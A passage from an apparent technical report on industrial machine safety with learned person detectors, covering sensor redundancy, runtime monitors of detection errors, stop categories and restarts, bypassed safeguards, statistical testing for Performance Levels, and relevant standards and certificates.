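Using different kinds of sensors should reduce shared errors further. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of sunlight that blinds a camera while a radar keeps working. But if both sensors send their data through one computer, a software fault can freeze or delay the data before the computer combines them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) distinguishes redundant sensors from independent ones. A camera and a lidar that feed a single picture of the surroundings are redundant but not independent, because independent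 sensors each need their own path from sensor to stop signal.

### The prototype from Pisa and Perugia

*AI-Driven Safety Systems* (Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) applies redundancy to hazards that manufacturers usually address only with warnings in the manual, such as a guard that someone has removed or tampered with. The design, from the universities of Pisa and Perugia and Italy's workplace accident insurer INAIL, combines a lathe with a UR3e robot arm. Antennas locate radio tags in the operators' work clothes. Cameras detect printed markers on guards and other parts, and a learned detector finds the operators in the images.

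The decisions themselves come from fixed rules. For example, if the lathe is on and in automatic mode while its door guard is open, the software reports tampering. It can alert the operator or stop the machines.

Di Paco and colleagues claim that combining cameras and tags improves both *sensitivity*, the share of unsafe states that the system reports, and *specificity*, the share of safe states that it correctly treats as safe. They reason that both would have to fail at once for a wrong diagnosis. In the 1% example, however, both error rates fall to 0.01% only if the system can leave undecided the 1.98% of cases where the camera and tag disagree. If the camera reports an open guard and the tag reports a closed one, the machine must still either stop or carry on. Stopping every time raises false alarms to 1.99%, and carrying on every time raises misses to 1.99%.

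The claim can still hold if engineers adjust the detectors. Suppose a higher threshold makes each detector miss 2% of unsafe states but raise false alarms in only 0.4% of safe ones. If the machine stops when either detector reports danger, it misses 0.04% of unsafe states and raises false alarms in about 0.8% of safe ones. Both rates are lower than for a single detector with error rates of 1%. Only measurements can establish whether the detectors' errors are independent and the trade-off between misses and false alarms is favourable enough to achieve this. Di Paco and colleagues had no such measurements because they had not yet built and tested the prototype.

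Cameras and tags fail for mostly different reasons. Darkness affects the camera but not the antennas, and the camera can still detect a worker who has forgotten their tag. *Beyond the Bleep*, a blog post by a company that sells AI cameras for forklifts, says that someone always forgets their tag in a building with 200 workers and 50 temporary staff. But the steel body of a lathe can both hide a worker from the camera and block their tag's signal.

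The prototype's wiring is more convincing than its statistics. When the operator turns a switch to "Enable AI", the AI module checks its sensors and sends back an "AI-Ready" signal. The signal uses *normally closed* logic, so it stays on while the system is working and a broken wire or dead module interrupts it. The machines stop if the signal is lost or the module's two output channels don't match. The lathe's safety controller checks for these faults and passes the stop to the robot's safety terminal. Relays keep the AI module's circuits separate from those of the machines, so a short circuit in one doesn't damage the other.

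The type of stop depends on the hazard. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, which is safest but may ruin a workpiece that has taken hours to machine. A category 2 stop halts the robot but leaves its power on, and the lathe can keep running if it endangers nobody.

This wiring reliably shows that the module is connected and that its channels agree. The channels can still agree when the learned detector misses an operator, because one module controls both. When the AI is off, the machines work like conventional ones with their usual guards, but the robot cannot enter its collaborative mode. In that mode, the AI module is therefore more than an addition to existing safeguards. If the module is wrong, the arm's built-in safety functions, which meet Performance Level d, still provide protection.

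### Whether learned models belong in safety functions

Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today that a robot's safety layer should never depend on AI. He is the chief administrative and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, which makes warehouse robots, according to MarketScale's *Robot Safety Is a Survival Skill, Not a Perk*. Bearman accepts AI for navigation and routing, but wants the safety layer to follow rules that engineers can verify and to stop the robot even when the navigation software misreads the scene.

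The best argument for safeguards that do not depend on the learned model is that an engineer can list the ways a relay or scanner fails and check that each one stops the machine. A learned detector can miss a crouching person even when all its hardware and software work as designed, so checking for faults would not reveal the problem.

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring RAS operation*, are more open to learning but reach a similar practical conclusion. They describe a neural network that uses an overhead camera to detect a robot and its operator, and recommend it as more flexible than a fence. But they warn that the method has no certification for industrial use and should not be a cobot's only safety system. Their example supports this warning because it discards detections with less than 80% confidence and rates a situation as safe until the boxes around the person and robot overlap,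 which leaves hardly any distance for stopping.

One argument for allowing learned safety functions is that conventional scanners cannot tell a person from a pallet and stop the machine for either. *Beyond the Bleep* argues that drivers whose trucks slow down at every rack look for ways to bypass the system, and Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Warehouse Safety* says that constant alarms make people react with less urgency. Vendors wrote both, but the Yorkshire case shows that companies do disable safeguards. The argument is even stronger in narrow aisles, where the scanner may be off, and for detecting tampering with guards, where the usual alternative is an instruction in a manual. A detector that misses one person in twenty would be a poor replacement for a scanner, but it is better than no detector.

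Several proposals lie between these positions. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* proposes combining intelligent perception with a "deterministic safety kernel", a small program that always gives the same output for the same input. Hawkins, in *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, proposes a single safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough, covering both the AI and the whole machine. *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*, from the American trade association A3, says that autonomy is increasing the need for AI in safety, and that companies may consider perception modules from road vehicles for warehouse robots. David Brandt of Teradyne Robotics, the parent of Universal Robots, told Automation World that safety is deterministic and AI probabilistic, but he is also working on AI that would keep robots inside virtual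 fences.

If a learned detector can only add stops, a person it misses is no worse off than without it, provided that nobody shortens the scanner's field or removes a fence because the detector is there. Telling people from pallets saves time mainly when the detector can also cancel stops, which lets the truck drive closer to whatever the detector labels a pallet. If a truck meets people in its protective field 20 times a shift and the detector mislabels 1% of them, the truck would wrongly keep driving about once every five shifts. A designer could limit the truck to a crawl whenever the detector cancels a stop and fit a bumper that stops the truck on contact, so that the worker's safety does not depend on the label.

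## Detecting bad information and stopping safely

A truck can respond to bad information only if something detects the problem. While the machine is working, a *runtime monitor* checks whether the detector's output is good enough to rely on. If it isn't, the machine has to slow down or stop, and stopping and restarting can both endanger people.

### Checks against physics and known objects

The simplest checks reject physically impossible data. Suppose the truck receives a worker's distance as 1,685 mm and, 20 milliseconds later, as 5,781 mm. The worker would have had to move at about 205 m/s, so at least one value is wrong. Unlike a checksum, this check also works when the value was wrong before it was sent.

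*ADAPT* (Huemer, Murschitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a driverless forklift for construction sites that discards a satellite reading if the position jumps by more than 0.5 m, then relies on its wheel and steering sensors. When the researchers replayed recorded drives without satellite data, the position error reached 0.37 m on a 39 m run. The forklift can therefore handle only short gaps in satellite data. The check would also miss an error that grows by a few centimetres with each reading.

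A worker in the middle of an open aisle can't suddenly disappear, so if the detector stops detecting one there, the truck can treat the area as occupied until another sensor shows that it is clear. Sensor readings can also conflict, for instance when a laser scanner measures an object where the detector reports nothing. The truck can then slow down at once, without waiting for a vote between sensors to settle which reading is right.

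An engineer can also place a test target in view, such as a printed human figure at the edge of the image, and have the software check that the detector reports it in every frame. The detector stops reporting the target if the lens gets dirty, someone knocks the camera or the lights fail. This check misses a frozen image, which still contains the target, but a lamp that blinks in a changing pattern reveals the freeze. A detector that finds an upright figure at the edge of the image may still miss a mechanic crouching in the middle.

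### Confidence scores and unfamiliar images

In the kitchen appliance factory, the software of Ünal and colleagues uses the detector's confidence scores to flag doubtful predictions before they become robot commands. This helps with uncertain detections, but when the detector misses a person, there may be no prediction to flag.

The scores can also be too high. About 90% of a well-calibrated detector's detections with a score of 0.9 are correct, but Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, warn that such scores are often poorly calibrated. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) reports, for example, that detectors identified people in some of 4,400 forest images that contained none, and gave high scores to small objects on the forest floor.

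*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) measured how well low confidence predicts missed objects in lidar data from road traffic. The metric, AUROC, is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen frame with a miss as more suspicious than a randomly chosen frame without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Low confidence scored 0.436, worse than guessing. This is probably because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss but also more easily detected objects, which raise the frame's highest confidence score.

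Another approach is to check whether an image resembles the training data. The nearest-neighbour method (KNN) stores the detector's internal values for the training images and measures how far a new image's values are from the closest stored ones. It might flag a hall full of steam if no training image showed any. But detectors also miss people in familiar scenes, such as a worker half hidden by a pallet. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested three such checks on ordinary photographs. The detector found 64.3% of the people across all the images, and between 65.1% and 65.5% of those in the images that the checks accepted.

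### Monitors trained to predict misses

A monitor can instead learn from the detector's mistakes. Engineers run the detector on labelled images, note where it missed something, and train a second model to predict these misses from the detector's internal values.

Yatbaz and colleagues built such a monitor for a lidar detector. It summarises the detector's internal values in each frame with a few statistics, such as the average and the maximum, and looks at how they change over four frames. The prediction step takes only 0.16 milliseconds, but the monitor is not very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.704. Catching more of the frames with a miss means raising many more false alarms:

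| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | Sound frames in which it raises a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | over 90% |

The detector missed something in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. At the 95% setting, the monitor would raise an alarm in about 79% of all frames, and in most of those the detector had missed nothing. If the truck from the earlier examples met the same mix of frames and slowed from 1.5 to 0.3 m/s during every alarm, it would average about 0.55 m/s. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend the monitor only as a supplement to other evidence.

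The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of monitor. Keser and Knoll compared their camera monitor with older ones on two sets of road images. With one detector, their monitor had the best AUROC, a score that covers all thresholds, but it overlooked 21% of the frames in which the detector missed an object, while a simpler monitor overlooked 6%. In another test, their monitor overlooked only 3%, but its other scores imply that nearly a third of its alarms were false.

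### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

Zimmermann and colleagues monitor YOLOv8, a widely used detector, using DINO, a separate general vision model that learned from images without labels. They assume the detector is probably working well when its internal values fit DINO's description of the same image.

The monitor takes YOLOv8's internal values at three scales, for small, medium and large objects, and combines them. It then relates them to DINO's description and reduces each side to a list of 64 numbers. Each list defines a direction in a 64-dimensional space, and the monitor calculates the cosine of the angle between the two:

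cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. During training, the monitor learns to make the angle between them small for images in which YOLOv8 found everyone and large for images in which it missed at least one person. In use, it accepts an image if the cosine is above 0.843, an angle below about 33 degrees. Two random directions in so many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the monitor should reject an image if the values are meaningless.

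The test used 2,693 ordinary photographs showing 10,777 people. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the photographs and 84.5% of those in the photographs that the monitor accepted. The monitor only sorts images and does not improve the detector, which still missed nearly one person in six in the accepted photographs. With a monitor that learned from DINO's description alone, YOLOv8 found 69.1% of the people in accepted photographs, so YOLOv8's internal values contribute a lot. The angle contributes little, since replacing it with an ordinary classifier lowered the share found only to 83.7%.

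Zimmermann and colleagues do not report what share of all images the monitor rejects, which a buyer would also want to know. They set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the monitor rejects about 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 found everyone. The overall share also includes the many images in which YOLOv8 missed someone and the monitor correctly rejected the image.

Their figures do give a minimum for the number of people in the refused images. YOLOv8 found about 6,930 people and missed about 3,850. Even if everyone it found was in an accepted image, a recall of 84.5% on those images means it missed only about 1,270 people in them. The refused images must therefore contain at least 2,580 people whom YOLOv8 missed, which is two thirds of all its misses and 24% of everyone in the test. The monitor could also refuse many images. If half the photographs contained a miss and the monitor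 refused 70% of those, it would refuse 37.5% of all photographs, and a truck that stopped at every refusal would get little work done.

The paper's claims about unfamiliar images do not hold up. Its abstract promises strong performance on six unfamiliar kinds of image and large margins over simpler methods, and its conclusion gives a recall of 85% for unfamiliar images too. Its own results table shows much lower figures:

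| Images | YOLOv8, no monitor | Accepted by KNN | Accepted by the new monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 14.3% | 19.3% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 29.5% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 32.8% | 36.2% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Average of the six unfamiliar kinds | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

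The average is 34.2%, only 1.4 percentage points better than KNN's, and KNN did better on sketches and handmade objects. On average, the detector missed about two thirds of the people in unfamiliar images that the monitor had accepted. That also contradicts the idea that unfamiliar input reliably separates the two directions.

Bad weather is the most relevant row because few trucks will encounter cartoon images. The monitor raised recall by 5 points in bad weather, but the detector still missed 29% of the people in accepted images. The monitor can still rank unfamiliar images fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.803 against 0.689 for KNN, so a stricter threshold might reject more of the bad ones. A company would need labelled images from its own site to find that threshold.

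The computer has to run both YOLOv8 and DINO, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay. The monitor would probably accept a frozen picture of an empty aisle, so it cannot replace the watchdogs and deadline monitors described earlier.

### Slowing down and stopping

These monitors assess each frame as a whole and don't show where the missed person is, so the machine can't steer around that person and has to slow down or stop. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

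| Response | What the machine does | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Continues at a lower speed | Some source of information about people |
| Category 2 stop | Brakes under control and holds its position with the power on | Power, motors and controller, for as long as it holds |
| Category 1 stop | Brakes under control, then cuts the power | Power, motors and controller until standstill, then the brakes |
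| Category 0 stop | Cuts the power immediately | The mechanical brakes |

Slowing down is a suitable response to a doubtful frame, provided that a laser scanner or another safeguard still protects people. It also makes a monitor's frequent false alarms easier to tolerate, because each one slows the machine instead of stopping it. If the detector's data stop arriving but the controller still works properly, the machine can make a controlled stop, which is gentler on the load and keeps a robot arm on its planned path.

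If the controller may be faulty, a category 0 stop is the safer choice because it does not depend on the controller. However, the joints of an arm may brake at different rates, so the arm can swing off its path. Category 1 and 2 stops need a backup in case the controller fails during the stop. For category 1, a timer can cut the power after a set time, even if the machine is still moving. For category 2, a separate safety function can cut the power if it detects movement during the hold.

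### When stopping is dangerous

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping an action midway can create new risks, so engineers should define in advance how the machine will exit each action.

If a robot arm has pinned someone against a table, a category 0 stop cuts power to the motors, but the brakes then lock the arm in place and it keeps pressing. An arm that still has power could back away, but this helps only if it moves in the right direction and nobody is behind it. Colleagues therefore need a way to move the arm by hand after a stop. Releasing a brake may let the arm drop, so they may have to support it first.

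A category 0 stop cuts power, so a magnetic gripper that needs power to hold a part will drop it. If the gripper keeps its hold, the part stays suspended, possibly above the person for whom the machine stopped, and lowering it automatically could crush them. The construction forklift of Huemer and colleagues partly guards against this by measuring the pressure in its lifting cylinder. The pressure falls when the descending forks touch something that takes part of the load, so the forklift would detect a person underneath only after the load had begun to press on them.

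A vehicle on a slope needs its brakes even after it has stopped. If a truck holds its position with its motor and then loses power, it starts to roll unless a mechanical brake engages. On a 10% slope, ignoring friction, it would roll about half a metre in the first second. A truck also takes longer to stop when it is moving downhill. On the same slope, the truck from the earlier examples would decelerate at about 2 m/s² instead of 3 m/s², and its protective separation distance would rise from 1.685 m to about 2.25 m.

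Underground mines in the United States use proximity detection systems, which slow or stop a vehicle when a worker wearing a transmitter comes close. Bellanca's *Mobile PDS User Feedback* reports on interviews with 223 people at seven mines. Some worried that a vehicle with a failed system could block an escape route, or that people could trip while getting around a stopped one. Interviewees also complained of sharp braking during unnecessary stops. These are concerns from people who work with the systems, not counts of accidents.

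To find such problems before they cause an accident, Gill-Lakhowal recommends randomly timed tests that withdraw the machine's permission to act and compare its behaviour with the approved plan. Tests of the truck should include moments when it is on a ramp, has its forks raised or is blocking an exit.

### Restarting

After an emergency stop, the construction forklift stays still until a person tells it to continue. A lamp on the outside signals the problem, and the supervisor decides whether the forklift can carry on. If it can, the supervisor presses a button on a safety-rated remote control and the forklift resumes the interrupted task. Otherwise the supervisor drives it by hand. The forklift in Washington State restarted once its sensor field was clear, without requiring a person's confirmation.

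A worker can press the reset button while someone is still in the danger zone. The worker who restarted the robot at Ottogi SF believed that the cell was empty. The reset button should therefore be outside the danger zone, out of reach from inside, and with a view of the whole zone. If a corner is hidden, the designer can add a second button there. The worker then has to press that button first, walk out, and press the outer one within a set time. This makes the worker check the hidden corner, but someone else could still enter afterwards, so people who go in to do repairs also need lockout.

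It is also safer if the reset only permits a restart and a separate command starts the movement. On the construction forklift, one press does both. With a remote control, the supervisor can also press the button from a place with a poor view. For most stops, Huemer and colleagues consider it enough to check that the path in front of the forklift is clear. But the forklift detects obstacles only in the forward direction, because it moves towards its forks slowly and only for short distances. The supervisor should therefore check the fork side too before pressing the button.

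The machine also needs good information again before it restarts. If a truck restarts after a single acceptable frame, it may alternate between stopping and starting. A designer can require, say, two seconds of acceptable frames. The designer can also have the truck delete its old list of people and check whether its last command still makes sense before it moves. The mine trucks that drove off as workers were about to board them were following a command from before the stop.

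### False stops and bypassed safeguards

In 303 minutes of operation, Huemer and colleagues' forklift handled 84 pallets and needed 25 interventions. About two thirds of the interventions, roughly one every 18 minutes, followed stops by the collision avoidance system. Dust caused some of these stops, and many occurred near the edge of the forklift's map. People in the forklift's path rarely caused them. The forklift needed 5.9 interventions an hour in sunshine and 2.5 in rain, partly because there was less dust in the rain.

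The interventions took about three minutes in total, or some 7.5 seconds each, apart from one satellite fault that took an engineer ten minutes. Such short interventions are good for productivity, but a supervisor who presses the confirmation button 26 times in an eight-hour shift, almost always with nobody in the way, may eventually press it out of habit without looking. The test took place at a single site with unusually strict safety settings, so other sites may have fewer false stops.

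Some people go further and switch the safeguard off. In February 2024, the German accident insurers (DGUV) published *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey of 839 people, most of them safety specialists. The participants estimated that companies bypass safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. Asked which tasks lead to this most often, 63.3% named finding and clearing faults.

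In companies where managers tolerated bypassing, 36.8% of participants knew of an accident it had caused, compared with 17.9% in other companies. The survey recruited participants through trade fairs and social media, among other channels, and the percentages come from their estimates rather than from inspections. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), an earlier German study, also examined about 200 machines. According to DGUV, it found that companies bypassed over a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines.

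EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports that bypassing causes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, citing the same survey. But the survey asked whether an accident had ever happened, not how many happened each year, so the figure must come from some further calculation.

None of these figures show that false stops cause bypassing. The German survey did not ask about false stops, and only 14.9% of its participants thought that people often or permanently bypass devices such as light barriers, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. DGUV's explanation is that devices such as light barriers interfere less with work, an advantage that a scanner or camera would lose if it kept stopping the machine for no reason.

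Evidence from mines also hints at a link between false stops and bypassed safeguards. In *Task Technology Fit Assessment for Mobile Proximity Detection*, Swanson notes that a miner died after disabling the detection system on a mining machine. Swanson also mentions a concern that unnecessary stops encourage the wrong behaviour, but does not connect this to the death. In Bellanca's interviews, workers rated their confidence that the system would prevent a collision from 0 to 10. Average ratings at each mine ranged from 5.7 to 8.0, and only the mine they worked at made a significant difference. To test the link, a study would have to count false stops and bypassed safeguards on the same machines.

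Even without that proof, companies have good reason to record every stop and its cause. Huemer and colleagues suggest keeping a larger distance from people and moving obstacles and a smaller one from fixed objects. This would reduce false stops, but a worker would get the larger distance only if the system labelled them correctly. One option for clearing faults does not depend on labels. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* recommends special operating modes for tasks in which the normal safeguards get in the way. The machine can then move slowly while the worker holds down a switch, so the worker can watch the fault happen without disabling any safeguards.

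## How much testing a person detector needs

Before a learned detector can replace a fence or a laser scanner, its maker has to show that it rarely misses anyone. For ordinary safety devices, ISO 13849-1 expresses reliability as a Performance Level from a to e, which depends mainly on the average number of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if the device can no longer protect people, for example because a relay's contacts have welded together and can't cut the power. Level d means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, but at least one per ten million hours.

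A manufacturer can estimate how often a relay fails dangerously without running it for a million hours. Relays wear out through switching, so a laboratory can switch a batch of them once a second and count the failures. Suppose a tenth of them have failed dangerously after two million operations each, which takes 23 days. On a machine that switches its relay 20 times an hour, two million operations take 100,000 hours, so the average rate is about one dangerous failure per million hours. A second relay and a circuit that checks both can lower the rate much further.

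A learned detector doesn't wear out, and it normally produces the same result every time it processes the same image. If it misses a mechanic kneeling beside a yellow cabinet, it will miss them again whenever that scene recurs, and so will every other truck with the same software. Engineers call this a systematic fault, unlike the random faults of hardware. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), identical to the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, concludes that safety functions with AI need extra attention to systematic faults.

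A failure rate per hour also depends on the site. Suppose a detector misses everyone who kneels and nobody else. In a warehouse where someone kneels in front of a truck once a year, it has one dangerous miss in 8,760 hours, which is already too many for level a. In a workshop where this happens ten times a day, the same detector has one every 2.4 hours.

### Three million hours without a miss

If a detector misses a share p of people, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a value of p close to 3/n. So after a test with no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The same rule works for hours of operation:

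| Performance Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than one in | Failure-free hours needed | Machine-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| b | 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| c | 333,000 hours | 1 million | 114 |
| d | 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 |
| e | 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,425 |

A fleet of 100 trucks running day and night would need almost three and a half years to log the 3 million hours required for level d. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. If the supplier updated the model during the test, the hours logged before the update would be evidence about a different model.

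Many of those hours would provide no evidence about missed detections, because a detector can't miss anyone in an empty hall. Counting encounters makes more sense. An encounter starts when a person comes close enough to need protection and ends when they leave. Showing that the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000 encounters takes 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. A company could stage them in 50 hours at one a minute.

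But one miss in 1,000 encounters is far too many for level d. A truck that meets people 20 times in an eight-hour shift has 2.5 encounters an hour, so it would miss someone about every 400 hours. To reach level d on that truck, the detector would have to miss fewer than one person in 2.5 million encounters, and showing this would take 7.5 million encounters without a miss.

A detector also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that misses one person in 1,000 passes the 3,000-encounter test about 5% of the time. One that misses one in 2,000 passes 22% of the time, and one that misses one in 10,000 still fails about a quarter of the time.

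### Why frames and average precision mislead

Developers usually count video frames, which are much easier to collect than encounters. But frames of one encounter are not independent, because they show the same person in almost the same posture and light. Suppose a company films 300 encounters for ten seconds each at 30 frames a second, and the detector finds the person in all 90,000 frames. The company has 300 trials, so the rule puts the miss rate below one in 100. Counting each frame as a trial would wrongly put it below one in 30,000.

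Encounters may not be independent either. If five colleagues each walk past the truck 600 times along the same line, the test covers only five people and one route. A useful test has to vary the people, their clothing and posture, what they carry, the lighting and the direction they come from.

Average precision, the usual score for detectors, does not distinguish brief misses from lasting ones. Suppose two detectors each miss 500 of 10,000 labels, where each label marks one person in one frame. One detector misses 500 different people for a single frame each, which delays braking only briefly. The other misses five crouching people for 100 frames each, which is ten seconds at ten frames a second, and the truck may hit all five. The two detectors could have the same average precision. The score also gives a person 40 m away as much weight as one right in front of the truck.

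### The Fraunhofer procedure

In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (2026), Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, work through the development of a person detector for a robot arm in a production hall. The arm must stop when a person comes near but keep working when a driverless truck passes. The researchers found no full method for machine learning in industrial safety, so they borrowed a five-step cycle from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles.

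The first step is to set the requirements. Kurzidem and colleagues require that a forceful collision between the arm and a person be improbable, and from this they derive a limit on missed people, at Performance Level b. The limit applies within the *operational design domain*, a written description of the conditions in which the system has to work. Theirs covers dust, lighting, the layout of the hall and the people in it, who walk at up to 1.6 m/s and move their limbs at up to 2 m/s. Nobody can write down exactly what a person looks like, so this description and the training data together have to serve as the specification.

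Three ceiling cameras recorded colour and depth from different angles, so that if an obstacle hid a person from one camera, another could see them. The team looked for scenes that are difficult for detectors and recorded more of any kind the collection lacked.

The *model* step combines a learned detector with a conventional program that reacts to movement. This program can detect a moving worker even in an unusual posture or a fire protection suit. Both could miss an unconscious worker lying still. The program also reacts to passing trucks, so unless something tells trucks and people apart, it will cause the stops that the learned model was supposed to avoid.

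In the *evaluation*, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people in 2,520 frames, or about 25%. The team had deliberately chosen difficult images, so the detector would probably miss fewer people on a normal day. Kurzidem and colleagues then consider a system that combines nine consecutive frames. If each frame has an independent 25.18% chance of a miss, the chance of nine misses in a row is 0.2518⁹, or about four in a million, which is below the limit of one in 100,000 for level b.

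That limit is per hour, but four in a million is the chance for one group of nine frames. With 2.5 encounters an hour and nine frames to find each person, the rate would be just above the limit for level b. With ten encounters an hour, it would be about four times the limit.

The assumption of independence matters far more. Kurzidem and colleagues say the calculation holds only if the frames are independent and the detector has no systematic errors, and they describe several such errors. The detector can fail when someone bends down to tie a shoe or carries a box that hides most of their body, and both last much longer than nine frames. If only 1% of the misses had a lasting cause, the system would still miss about one person in 400, however many frames it combined. Collecting nine frames at ten frames a second also takes up to 0.9 seconds, during which a person walks 1.44 m.

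In the last step, *mitigation*, the team returns to whichever earlier step offers the best remedy. Kurzidem and colleagues chose several cameras for hidden people and the motion program for unusual postures. For unexpected clothing, they suggest more varied training images. If no remedy works, the developers have to renegotiate the requirement with everyone involved, which might mean slowing the arm or adding a fence.

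They conclude that nobody can set a definite performance requirement for the model at the start, so developers have to refine it with each round. They also advise counting missed people directly, because average precision hides dangerous errors. Developers still do much of the work by hand, such as looking through individual frames for errors with a common cause. The procedure is good for finding a detector's weaknesses, but it has not yet produced evidence that this detector meets even level b.

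### What the standards contribute

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect safety. Applied to the driverless truck, its levels look like this:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in a safety-related system | A learned detector that stops the truck |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system but makes no decisions, for example in diagnosis | A model that reports a dirty lens |
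| B1, B2 | Helps only during development | A tool that generates test scenes |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A detector that slows the truck early, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | A route planner kept separate from the scanner and brakes |

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, developers can fill the gaps in those standards with additional methods. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, deep learning models, which include most person detectors, are more likely to fall in Class II or III. The edition also limits levels A to C to models that learn only during development, which excludes a detector that keeps learning in use.

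One of its suggestions is to redesign the machine so that the AI falls under level C. If a laser scanner with Performance Level d still stops the truck, the learned detector itself no longer has to be shown to meet level d. A test with 3,000 encounters is then a reasonable way to find out whether the detector is useful.

The report recommends checking whether the test data cover every dangerous situation in the risk assessment and every reasonable variation of it, whether there are enough data, and whether the results stay the same when the input changes slightly. It derives the size of the test from the target failure rate and the desired confidence, as in the calculation above. The report acknowledges that this gives a statistical bound rather than a hard limit, and that the bound holds only if the test scenes resemble those at work.

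TR 5469 gives advice but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC plans to set them in the first part of a three-part successor, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TS 22440), including requirements for AI inside a safety function. The second part will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and the third will give examples. The third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Fraunhofer IKS belongs to the working group, and Kurzidem and colleagues write that developers cannot apply the specification yet.

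IEC TS 62998 deals with the sensors themselves. General safety standards specify how reliable the electronics must be but give little guidance on judging whether a sensor can detect a person in fog or low sun. The first part of the series, from 2019, provides that guidance for sensors that have no adequate standard of their own. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), the Slovenian edition of a draft that will turn this part into a full standard, matches classes of sensors to Performance Levels and limits how often the surroundings may cause a sensor to lose its ability to detect people. The draft passed its vote in May 2026, and the IEC final draft is due in February 2027.

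The third part, from 2023, covers machine learning. The IEC requires manufacturers to assure the quality of their training data, check how the data affect detection, and check the response time. They must also test the sensor within and at the limits of what it has to detect, such as the darkest clothing. These requirements are sensible, but this part does not specify how many test encounters are needed or how to find the postures that a neural network misses.

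### What the certificates cover

Several products for fenceless work received safety certificates in 2026, and their makers often mention AI alongside the certificates. ADAR One, the ultrasonic sensor described earlier from the Norwegian company Sonair, reached Performance Level d in June. According to New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*, the assessment used IEC 61496, the standard for devices such as light curtains and laser scanners. All About Industries describes the sensor as a layer that sits beneath any camera or AI software and independently checks whether the space around a robot is safe. The certificate therefore covers the detection of people and objects by sound, but not any camera model that Sonair's customers might run on top.

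In February, Mantis Robotics announced a certificate for its MR-1 robot arm. TechIntelPro's *Mantis MR-1 First Fenceless High-Speed Robot Certified* (2026) repeats the company's description of the arm as powered by "Physical AI" and names ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1 as the standards for the certificate. Rocking Robots reports that all 47 of the arm's safety functions have Performance Level d and that the arm detects objects by measuring their distance. Neither report mentions a certificate for a learned model that recognises people.

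The Sensory Robotics SR-1 also measures distance, by timing reflected light. It stops the robot if "someone or something" gets too close, according to Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026). Like a laser scanner, it does not have to recognise people, so an assessor can test it with simple objects of known size and reflectivity.

The German manufacturer LUIS comes closest to offering a safety detector based on machine learning. It sells what it calls the first safety AI camera for commercial vehicles and mobile machines, which runs an object-detection model in the camera itself. But LUIS applies the term "functionally safe" to the camera's communication with the vehicle, and safe communication does not prevent missed detections. Another camera-based system, which can tell people from other objects, is still a prototype, according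 to Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*.

None of these announcements describes a learned person detector certified as a safety function, and no such product appears to be on the market in late 2026. Companies do not publish every certificate, so one may exist. "PL d certified" on a robot with AI may refer only to its emergency stop and speed limit, so a buyer should ask for the certificate and check which function it covers, at which level and under which conditions.

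### Simulation

A simulator can produce a million encounters in a short time, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a worker falling in front of a truck. It also records exactly where everyone was, so nobody has to label the images. TR 5469 recommends simulation for these reasons, but advises developers to check the simulator first and compare its results with real tests.

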